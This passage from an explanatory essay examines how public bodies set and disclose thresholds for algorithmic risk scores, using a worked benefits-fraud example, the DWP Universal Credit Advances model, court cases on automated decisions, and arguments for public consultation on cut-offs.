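A threshold determines how many people an organisation flags, but the harm also depends on what the organisation does to them. McKay describes Keith White, a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018. If a flag had instead led to a phone call before his court date, a mistaken flag would have taken a few minutes of his time.

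The benefits office could raise its threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, or it could keep the threshold, pay everyone on time and send flagged claimants a letter asking for a payslip. To compare the two approaches, suppose, as before, that a missed claim costs €450, while a wrongly held payment costs €50 in staff time and does €400 of harm to the claimant. Suppose also that the letter does €20 of harm to an honest claimant and catches 80% of the misstated claims that a hold would have caught.

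| Rule | Correct claims flagged | Misstated claims missed | Harm to honest claimants | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payment at 0.2 | 90 | 20 | €36,000 | €49,500 |
| Hold payment at 0.5 | 18 | 55 | €7,200 | €32,850 |
| Send letter at 0.2 | 90 | 36 | €1,800 | €22,500 |

Raising the threshold saves €16,650 a week, and switching to letters saves €27,000. Switching to letters affects five times as many honest people as raising the threshold, but the total harm to them is a quarter as large. Letters would still be the better choice if they caught only a little more than half of the misstated claims that holds would catch.

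These savings depend on the letter being mild and reasonably effective. If claimants learned that they could ignore it, more of them might misstate their income. An organisation also has to keep the mild action from becoming a harsh one, as it did when Michigan treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud. Some situations have no mild option, such as when a hotline worker believes a child is in immediate danger.

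Softer actions can also work well in real settings. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested ways to get people summoned for minor offences to come to court. A clearer summons form reduced missed appearances by 13%, and text reminders reduced them by 21%. A court can send reminders to everybody, so it doesn't need a score to decide who gets one. The cost formula gives the same answer, because the best threshold approaches zero as the cost of a wrong flag approaches zero.

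Kentucky's score combined the risk of missing court with the risk of being arrested again, which would have made it harder to match the action to the problem. Two defendants could score 14, one because he was likely to forget his court date and the other because he was likely to commit a crime. A text message reminder might help the first defendant but would do little about the second. Separate scores would have let the state attach a different action to each risk.

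### Is the threshold the strongest lever?

The case for the threshold is that a manager can change it in an afternoon, without new data or a new model, and reverse the change if the result is bad. British police chiefs reversed a threshold change within weeks. Where a flag triggers an automatic action and the scores rank people reasonably well, no other setting gives such quick control over how many people the system affects. The strongest reason to adjust it before discussing deeper questions is that people may be losing their benefits in the meantime.

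But reversing a threshold doesn't undo its past effects, and Keith White can't get his 83 days back. Changing the action can be as quick as changing the threshold, as when Michigan's agency switched off automatic fraud findings. Even changing the target needn't be slow or expensive. Optum, for example, tested its revised score on data it already had.

Critics argue that debates about cut-offs distract from larger choices, including whether to classify people at all. A Kentucky legislator could compare cut-offs of 10 and 14 without asking whether anyone should stay in jail because they cannot afford bail. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023. Rotterdam replaced scoring with random selection, although someone still had to decide how many people to investigate and what an investigation would involve.

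The critics are right about the order of the questions, though a careful discussion of a threshold can also raise the earlier ones. Estimating the harm of a wrong flag requires knowing what happens to the person flagged. In the benefits example, holding a payment justifies a threshold of 0.5, while sending the letter justifies one of about 0.16. An office that sets the threshold first will have to recalculate it when it changes the action.

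## What do public records say about threshold choices?

A benefits office that has settled its threshold and the action it will take can record both on a single page. For the office with 1,000 weekly claims, a useful record would contain:

- the value: the office holds payment on claims that score 0.2 or more
- who chose it and when: a named manager and a date
- the alternatives: 0.1 and 0.5, with the numbers each would flag and miss
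- the reason: the office considers a missed claim four times as bad as a wrong flag
- the errors: 90 correct claims flagged and 20 misstated ones missed per 1,000, broken down by group
- the conditions for change: for example, a review if fewer than one in ten of the claims scoring just above 0.2 turn out to be misstated

A threshold's value is the easiest item to publish, but readers learn little from it alone. HMRC, the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for people still claiming Child Benefit after more than 12 weeks abroad. When it expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped an early check against payroll records. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning in this rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.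 A record that gave only the 12-week limit would have left out the removal of the payroll check, which caused the harm. HMRC had made no formal risk assessment, so nobody had to estimate beforehand how many eligible people would lose money.

### Which templates have room for a threshold?

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed a short standard document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Of the main templates, theirs comes closest to the list above, with one field for decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them, and another for error rates by group. Ideally, a digital card would also have a slider that shows the errors at other thresholds. The example card, for a program that detects smiles, reports error rates at a threshold of 0.5, where four kinds of error are in a similar range. But the developers who write model cards often don't know which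 threshold a deployer will use.

Government templates mostly describe the system as a whole. In Britain, public bodies publish records of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the Netherlands has an Algorithm Register. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that rates a planned system's impact from level I to level IV. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation.

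| Template | Closest fields to a threshold | Public? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | "Decision thresholds" | If the developer publishes it | Voluntary |
| UK transparency record | "System-level output", "Model performance" | Yes, except withheld fields | Government guidance has required it since 2024, but no statute does |
| Dutch register entry | "Considerations", "Technical design" | Yes | The government launched the register in 2022 without a statute requiring entries |
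| Canadian impact assessment | Questions about audit trails and changes to the system | Yes | A directive has bound federal departments since 2020; a 2025 revision gave existing systems until June 2026 to meet new requirements |
| EU technical documentation | "Main classification choices", "key design choices" and their rationale | No, it is for regulators | The Act has been in force since August 2024, but this duty doesn't apply yet |

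The EU documentation could include nearly everything on the list, since it also covers accuracy for particular groups and changes planned in advance. But a claimant can't read it, and it may omit a cut-off that the deployer chooses later. The Canadian questionnaire has no separate question about thresholds, but it can still reveal useful facts, as the assessment of Canada's visa triage did.

### How complete are the entries?

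*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations. The study did not check whether the cards reported thresholds, but a card without an evaluation section is unlikely to report one.

Britain's collection of transparency records grew from 33 in spring 2025 to 125 a year later. Only 11 of them mention fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

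A register entry can describe a rule without giving its numbers. The SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit in the Netherlands, has used risk profiles since 2017 to select people for checks. Its register entry, *Prevention & enforcement*, lists possible criteria such as the number of people registered at an address, but not what number would count as suspicious. Another criterion sensibly excludes anyone the agency has investigated recently, so that it doesn't keep selecting the same people, but the entry gives the length of that period only as "x". The entry also lists a data protection assessment in one field but describes it in another as still to come.

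The same page links to five similar algorithms, including ones for customs inspections and business subsidies. The impact assessment field is empty for all five, although four of them were in use. Five entries are too few to represent the whole register.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance, a loan that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers from later payments. Before Covid-19, a caseworker met every applicant. By the end of 2019, DWP had identified nearly 98,000 suspected cases of fraud, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to its heavily redacted data protection assessment of a model that went live in May 2022.

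DWP's public record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains that the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department mixes in a control group. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) found from the department's replies to information requests that this group consists of randomly chosen requests that the model did not score as high risk. The employee sees no score and doesn't know that the referral came from the model. This is a good safeguard, because someone who saw a high score might look harder for a reason to refuse.

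DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives some idea of how a wrong flag affects claimants. The median delay was zero days for requests that no fraud control picked out, and one day for those that the model flagged and staff then approved. Under the cost formula, a one-day delay would justify a fairly low threshold, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and these figures leave out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

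Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the model as flagging claimants whose scores are above "the relevant threshold". The public record doesn't give that threshold, and the template for the record has no field for it. The department withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model and what data it trained the model on.

The record covers the other items on the list only loosely. It gives the job title of the official responsible for the tool, but not who chose the cut-off. Under "Alternatives considered", it lists the department's other fraud controls but no alternative thresholds. The department retrains the model after "a significant reduction in performance" or if it finds statistical disparities, but the record doesn't define how large either must be.

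### What does "three times more effective" mean?

The department's main performance claim is that the model is about three times as effective as a random sample. The fairness assessment gives the figure as 2.9, which analysts calculated by comparing the share of high-risk requests that staff judged fraudulent with the share in a sample of both high-risk and low-risk requests.

The assessment describes this sample as combining the two kinds of request "in equal proportions", which probably means that the department sampled the same fraction of each kind, so that the sample resembled all requests. In that case, 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the base rate. The phrase can hardly mean that half the sample was high-risk requests, because the sample's fraud rate would then be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio of the high-risk rate to the sample's rate could not exceed 2.

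Readers can't calculate the precision from the ratio without knowing the base rate. Peter Schofield, then the department's top official, wrote to MPs that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of requests were fraudulent (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Yet its analysts must have had a fraud rate for their random sample to calculate the ratio of 2.9. The sample may have been too small for an official estimate, but the two rates would still have been more informative than their ratio.

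Schofield also disclosed that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, or about 2,300 a year, which directly saved less than £5 million. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The table combines these figures with three possible base rates. It assumes that there are a million requests a year, that the 2.9 applies to all three years, and that staff judge every referral correctly.

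| Fraudulent requests | Precision | Referrals a year | Referrals approved by staff | Share of fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 80,500 | 78,100 | 23% |
| 3% | 9% | 26,800 | 24,500 | 8% |
| 7.5% | 22% | 10,700 | 8,400 | 3% |

The highest rate is a rough guide based on the department's estimate that fraud and error made up between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25. All three rows fit the department's published ratio and number of rejections, so an outsider with only those figures can't tell whether the model delays 8,400 honest people a year or 78,100.

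Publishing the threshold alone wouldn't show which row is correct. If it were 0.1 and the scores were calibrated, every referred request would have at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent, so precision would be at least 10%, which rules out the first two rows. But if nobody knew whether the scores were calibrated, the threshold wouldn't rule out any row. The yearly number of referrals would be much more useful, and it is hard to see how a fraudster could exploit it. In July 2026 the department wrote to MPs about a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

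### Who gets referred?

The fairness assessment compares groups using ratios. The third column below shows how often the model referred a group's requests relative to the comparison group's, and the fourth shows how often staff rejected the referred requests. The last column is the product of the two, which gives the relative number of referrals judged correct by staff per request.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral judged correct | Correct referrals per request |
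|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff agreed with referrals from the older group much less often. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

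Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, but non-UK nationals with legitimate requests were roughly 2.3 times as likely to have them held for review as UK nationals with legitimate requests. The dispute over the COMPAS recidivism tool involved the same pattern of similar precision across groups but unequal false positive rates.

The department counts a result as good if the two published ratios point in the same direction. It therefore approved the results for couples and for people reporting an illness, because the model referred both groups less often and staff rejected a smaller share of their referrals. Both groups produced about a fifth as many correct referrals per request as their comparison groups (last column), but the model referred people with an illness 37% as often as others and couples 83% as often as single claimants. Its scores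 may overstate the risk for couples, though averages over all referrals can't prove this. The department's test can't detect the problem because it ignores the size of the ratios.

Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could test. It uses answers to its optional equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the people it had referred did, so the assessment has no results for race or sex. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier assessment, from February 2024, also found disparities, but that the department redacted which age groups and nationalities they affected.

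### The department and its critics

The department concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Its main argument is that an employee makes every decision to refuse an advance. It also points out, correctly, that checking everybody would burden far more honest claimants, but this doesn't show that the current threshold is the right one.

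Critics doubt that the results justify the intrusion. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the roughly 2,300 yearly rejections equal less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that such small gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department wouldn't tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. Schofield argues in his letter that the department's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud than the model has caught directly. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of the model itself.

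Big Brother Watch wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias, and describes this one as "riddled" with it. The published ratios don't fully support that description, because a group can be referred more often when more of its requests are fraudulent. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to justify, because the model refers them more often and a smaller share of those referrals are correct.

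The department says that publishing more would help fraudsters. That concern is reasonable for the exact features and weights, but the department has also refused to release the error rate. Currie and Spring examined 51 information requests about its automated fraud detection and found that it had fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16, and did not hold the information for the other four. It refused some people's requests for its 2024 fairness analysis but released the document to someone else. It released several documents only after a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, so people who accepted the first refusal never saw them.

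Some outside bodies have seen more information about the model than the public has. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into the model and decided to take no further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information from the department satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is reassuring, but other features can correlate with nationality, so it doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

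The department is now testing another model to help choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. It says some of the selection criteria must stay confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of these reviews find a payment error.

If the department leaves fields blank in a future transparency record, outsiders will be able to do little about it. People can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office when an information request is refused, but Selman points out that they can't do the same when a field is withheld from a transparency record.

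## Who can challenge a threshold, and should the public help to set it?

Someone who can't find out how an office chose its threshold may still be able to appeal against her own result. Suppose the benefits office holds a payment because the claim scored 0.27, over its threshold of 0.2. If the claimant proves that her employer reported the wrong wages, and her corrected score is 0.18, she wins. If the wages were right, an appeal about her score will fail, because her objection is to holding payments at 0.27. The threshold is a general policy, and an official who hears individual appeals may have no power to change it.

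American law has separated the two kinds of complaint for more than a century. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city had to hear property owners before charging each of them for part of a street's paving. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that Colorado didn't have to hear an owner before raising the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the government can't hear everyone when a rule affects thousands of people, and that they are protected by their power over those who make it. A threshold is much more like the 40% increase than the paving charge. A claimant who objects to a threshold therefore needs a law that lets her challenge the threshold itself, or a way to influence it before it takes effect.

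### Passenger records and credit scores

Airlines send EU governments their passengers' booking records. A unit in each country compares the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people nobody yet suspects of terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law behind this system without waiting for a wrongly flagged passenger to sue. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

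According to the judgment, at least five in six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on human review to be false positives, a precision of 17% at most. The Court accepted that high false positive rates may make such a system unsuitable and disproportionate, according to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023). But it set no maximum rate. It required the national units to review their criteria regularly, using past results to reduce false positives, and to have a person check every match. The people checking matches need their own clear written criteria.

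The Court gave different people different access to the criteria. A passenger need not see them while officials are handling her case, but she must understand enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she, unless state security is at risk. Data protection officers and regulators must have access too. Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article quotes the Court's ban on self-learning systems that change the assessment without human review. A program that moved its own cut-off every week without anyone checking would probably break that rule.

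In credit scoring, one company produces the score and another decides whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

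EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. Even then, people generally have the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The judgment therefore makes the agency's duties depend on how closely lenders follow its scores. It gives no figure for how often lenders must follow the scores before those duties apply, and no rule for choosing a cut-off. A borrower can use the judgment to find out about her score, but not to argue that the lender is too cautious.

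In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company has to explain about an automated credit assessment. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of such an assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that assessed her, later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value.

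The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand. A complex formula or a list of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that some information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

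An explanation of that kind can reveal roughly how far someone is from the threshold. The benefits office might tell a claimant that it would have paid her if her stated earnings had been €40 closer to the payroll record. She would then know that she had only just been flagged, but not why the office set the threshold where it did.

### Cameras in Cardiff and teachers in Houston

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its live face recognition cameras in Cardiff. The first court to hear the case noted that the supplier usually suggests a threshold but the user can change it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the deployments unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court didn't object to the match score, and it rejected Bridges' argument that the intrusion was disproportionate.

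The Court of Appeal's reasoning could extend to the threshold. If the law must limit whom an officer can put on a watchlist, there is a good argument that it should also limit how little a passer-by has to resemble someone on it before the police stop her. The court was firmer about bias, another reason the police lost. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons for this, but held that the police still had to check the software for bias.

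Houston's school district scored teachers on how much their pupils' test results improved, using software from the company SAS. The district sorted the scores into five bands, from well above average to well below, and used them when deciding whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could see the code. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. The district had also said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everybody else's score.

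The same judge rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Under his ruling, a public employer could rate its staff with a fairly poor measure, as long as anyone it wanted to dismiss could check the result. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The ruling would not have helped a teacher who confirmed that her score was correct, even if the boundary between two bands was harsh.

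### A right to run tests

A recent proposal would let people gather evidence without suing. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they got at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they got none. The gap probably exaggerates the value of evidence, because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and Stewart says such selection effects are almost certain. He also classified all the cases himself, and his counts of unsuccessful cases with evidence vary between seven and nine.

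Stewart wants anyone who receives a harmful decision to be able to submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see the resulting scores. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. He would limit gaming of fraud systems by letting people who challenge them run tests only through licensed representatives. He also thinks American lenders should have to disclose the threshold when they refuse credit.

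Being able to test altered versions of her own file would help an applicant challenge a bad score much more than a bad threshold. If every altered version had scored 0.42, she would have had no evidence that the threshold of 0.60 was too high. For that, she would need to know how well people who scored around 0.55 do the job, which only the employer could find out, by hiring some of them.

### When must an American agency consult the public?

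People can also take part before the rule exists. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency making a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice, a process known as notice and comment. Courts expect the agency to answer significant objections and can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't.

The Act exempts internal procedures, interpretations of existing rules and general statements of policy. An agency that wants to avoid consultation can therefore describe its cut-off as one of these. Federal appeals courts have had to decide when that description is fair.

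| Case | What the agency decided | Comment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) | The limit for aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, in corn was 20 parts per billion | Yes |
| *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) | Fences around dangerous animals had to be eight feet high | Yes |
| *Department of Labor v. Kast Metals* (1984) | A formula selected workplaces for safety inspections | No |
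| *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999) | Dangerous workplaces would be inspected unless they adopted safety measures beyond what the law required | Yes |

In the aflatoxin case, the Food and Drug Administration said that its limit only guided its enforcement. The court disagreed because the agency had treated the limit as binding. The agency continued to use such limits afterwards, but announced that they did not bind it or anyone else.

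*Hoctor* is the most useful case on numbers. The existing rule required sound fencing, and officials claimed that eight feet was merely an interpretation of it. Judge Richard Posner replied that interpreting "sound" could not yield eight feet, since seven or nine would have been just as reasonable. An agency that picks one number from a range of reasonable ones is making a rule. Much the same is true of a fraud threshold of 0.2, because a law against overpaying benefits does not imply any particular score.

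*Kast Metals* supports the opposite conclusion for many thresholds. If a score of 0.2 only sends a file to an investigator, a court could treat the threshold as a way of choosing whom to inspect, and exempt it. If the office automatically stops payments at 0.2, the threshold affects people much more directly and is harder to describe as internal procedure. The presence of a human decision-maker shouldn't alone decide whether a threshold is exempt. American judges ask whether officials treat the threshold as binding in practice, much as the European judges asked how strongly banks rely on a score.

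Another exemption covers rules about public benefits, loans and grants, where a bad cut-off can do great harm. The federal health department voluntarily consulted on such rules from 1971, but ended that policy in 2025. Other laws still require consultation for some programmes, including much of Medicare.

An agency that consults the public on a general rule can sometimes apply it later without proving the same point in every case. The Social Security Administration uses tables, adopted in 1978 after public comment, that combine age, education, experience and physical ability to determine whether a disabled person could find work. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the agency to rely on those tables instead of proving at every hearing that suitable jobs existed. Applicants could still argue that the tables didn't fit them. Someone who misses the consultation may therefore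 find it harder to challenge the general rule later.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas provides home care to people with severe disabilities through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and decided how many hours of help to give, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services introduced an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could no longer make exceptions.

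The plaintiffs said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours to about 32. The plaintiffs described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatment.

They won on procedural grounds. The department had published a notice about combining two care programmes, but the plaintiffs said it did not mention the new method of setting hours. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, because they were likely to prove that the notice violated the state's rulemaking law. It also held that they could challenge the rule without first appealing against each person's hours. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen issued a final ruling against the department and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted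 the rule properly.

The department got state legislators to approve the same algorithm as an emergency rule within days, without public comment. In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018), Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the case, objected that the only emergency was the department's wish to avoid the public. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt of court. De Liban wanted nurses to go back to deciding care hours, but a federal official told the state that the federal government would not approve a method based on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were overdue for their yearly assessment.

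The department then published a permanent rule for comment and held five public hearings, as it could have done in 2015. Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018, by which time almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 assessments were waiting. In April 2019 the Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, holding that the emergency rule was proper (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)). The dissenters thought the department had gone to the legislature to get around the judge's order.

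By then the department had replaced the algorithm with another method, and about 30 people had told De Liban's organisation that the new assessment had removed them from the programme, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The lawsuit forced the department to defend its method in public, though it won nobody a right to a particular number of hours. It also exposed mistakes in the software. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

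### Three cut-offs that went through public comment

US federal agencies have set numerical cut-offs in public for decades. Since 1988 the health department has published the concentration of each drug that counts as a positive result in a government employee's urine test. The first limit for opiates was 300 nanograms per millilitre. Poppy seeds and prescribed codeine can both produce that much, and medical reviewers cleared most of the people whom laboratories had reported. In 1995 the department proposed raising the limit to 2,000, and it made the change in 1998 after taking comments. It also required a test for a substance that the body produces from heroin but not from poppy seeds.

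Comments had a clearer effect on a later proposal. In 2004 the department proposed allowing tests of hair, saliva and sweat as well as urine. It dropped all three from the final rules in 2008 after commenters raised scientific and legal objections.

The rules for sharing out donated kidneys changed much more. In the 2000s the national transplant network considered favouring the patients who would gain the most years of life, which would have given younger patients many of the kidneys that were going to older ones. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings. A 2011 version would have given most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but the network abandoned it over concerns about age discrimination. Under the system that began in December 2014, the 20% of patients with the longest predicted survival get priority for only the best 20% of kidneys. David Robinson, who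 describes the process in *Voices in the Code* (2022), values the public's involvement, but it took about ten years.

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature told the state's sentencing commission to design a tool that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. The commission published drafts and held hearings, where most speakers opposed the whole idea. After several revisions, it adopted a tool in September 2019. It prompts judges to seek more information about people with unusually low or high scores but doesn't recommend a sentence, which is a milder use of the scores than many opponents had feared.

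### Should the public have a say?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made the best-known case for consultation in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that programmers change policy when they translate it into code, without the authority to make it. Programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. She wanted agencies to avoid automating policies that hadn't been through rulemaking, to keep records of how the computer reached each decision, and to let outsiders help test the software.

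Her argument applies especially to thresholds. A data scientist can estimate how many claims each cut-off would flag, but has no special authority to say that a missed claim is four times as bad as a wrong flag. The public can also supply facts. Officials know what an investigation costs them, but they may need claimants to tell them what happens when a payment is three weeks late. If the office has left that harm out of its calculation, a consultation is an inexpensive way to find out.

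Delay is the most serious objection. The Government Accountability Office looked at 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took an average of about four years. A hospital whose sepsis alerts jump by 43% within weeks can't wait that long, and neither can a bank facing a new kind of fraud. In Arkansas, delay also hurt the people whom consultation is meant to protect, although most of it came from the department's attempts to avoid consulting.

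The public can debate how bad each kind of error is without seeing the formula, which some officials don't want published because people could game it. Experts are needed to say what a score of 0.2 means, but not to decide whether a one-in-five chance of a misstated income justifies holding someone's rent money.

Consultation can also give the wrong people influence. Companies and pressure groups comment far more often than people who may one day be flagged, most of whom have never heard of the proposal. Comments are also easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fraudulent. Even a genuine majority may accept that thousands of welfare claimants will be wrongly investigated if its members never expect to be among them. Claimants therefore need rights they can enforce in court, even when the public supports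 a low threshold.

How much these objections matter depends on the setting. The case for consulting the public is strong where a flag can cause someone to lose her income or liberty and the threshold seldom changes. It is weak for a spam filter, because the operator may have to adjust the threshold daily and mistakes usually do little harm.

### Publishing the ratio and delegating the number

An agency can consult the public on how much weight to give each kind of error and let its staff set the threshold. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has long done something similar when advising the health service on whether to pay for new treatments. For years it published a range of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in good health. Committees applied that range to each treatment, and a council of 30 members of the public advised on the underlying values.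 In December 2025 the government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. The range was still open to political pressure, but because it was published, everybody could see the change and argue about how it would affect other patients.

The benefits office could publish its ratio of four to one in the same way. If misstated claims fell from 10% to 2%, staff could move the cut-off on the old scores from 0.2 to 0.58 without a new consultation, because the ratio would be the same. The office would still have to announce the new threshold and the expected errors. It would also have to disclose that its budget allows only 63 investigations a week, which puts the cut-off at 0.5 whatever ratio the public prefers.

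Suppose the office asks a panel of five citizens how many wrong flags are as bad as one missed claim, and they answer 1, 2, 4, 9 and 19. The average is 7, which gives a threshold of 1/8, or 0.125. But if the office first converts each answer into a threshold, it gets 0.5, 0.33, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which average about 0.24, almost twice as high. The median avoids this problem, since the middle answer, 4, converts to 0.2, which is also the middle threshold. An office that uses a panel should decide how to combine the answers before it hears them.

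Panels can change people's minds about errors. In a New Zealand study published in 2008, 11 women heard evidence about false alarms and missed cancers, then voted on whether the government should offer breast screening from the age of 40 instead of 50. Ten voted against it. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester weighed the accuracy of computer decisions against how easily they could be explained. The juries generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. These panels were small, and organisers can influence the result through their choice of experts. But the members had time to consider both kinds of error, unlike most people who send in a comment.

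### Limits set in law

A legislature could instead set outer limits and let the office choose any threshold within them. For example, it might require that the office wrongly flag no more than 12% of correct claims, and that at least 40% of its flags be right. The original threshold of 0.2, with a false positive rate of 10% and a precision of 47%, would meet both conditions, but a threshold of 0.1 would meet neither.

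When the base rate fell to 2%, precision at a threshold of 0.2 would drop to 14% and break the second limit, even though nobody had changed the threshold. Even at 0.5, precision would be only about 31%. The office would have to raise the threshold further, find better data or ask the legislature to relax the limit, and do so openly. A legal limit like this works only if someone measures the errors, so the law would also have to fund random checks.

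Legislators who set limits can't foresee every emergency, so the office also needs a way to act quickly. It could be allowed to change a threshold at once, with the change lapsing after 90 days unless the office has consulted the public by then. Under such a rule, the Arkansas department could have gone on assessing people in the summer of 2018, but it would have had to start its public hearings straight away.
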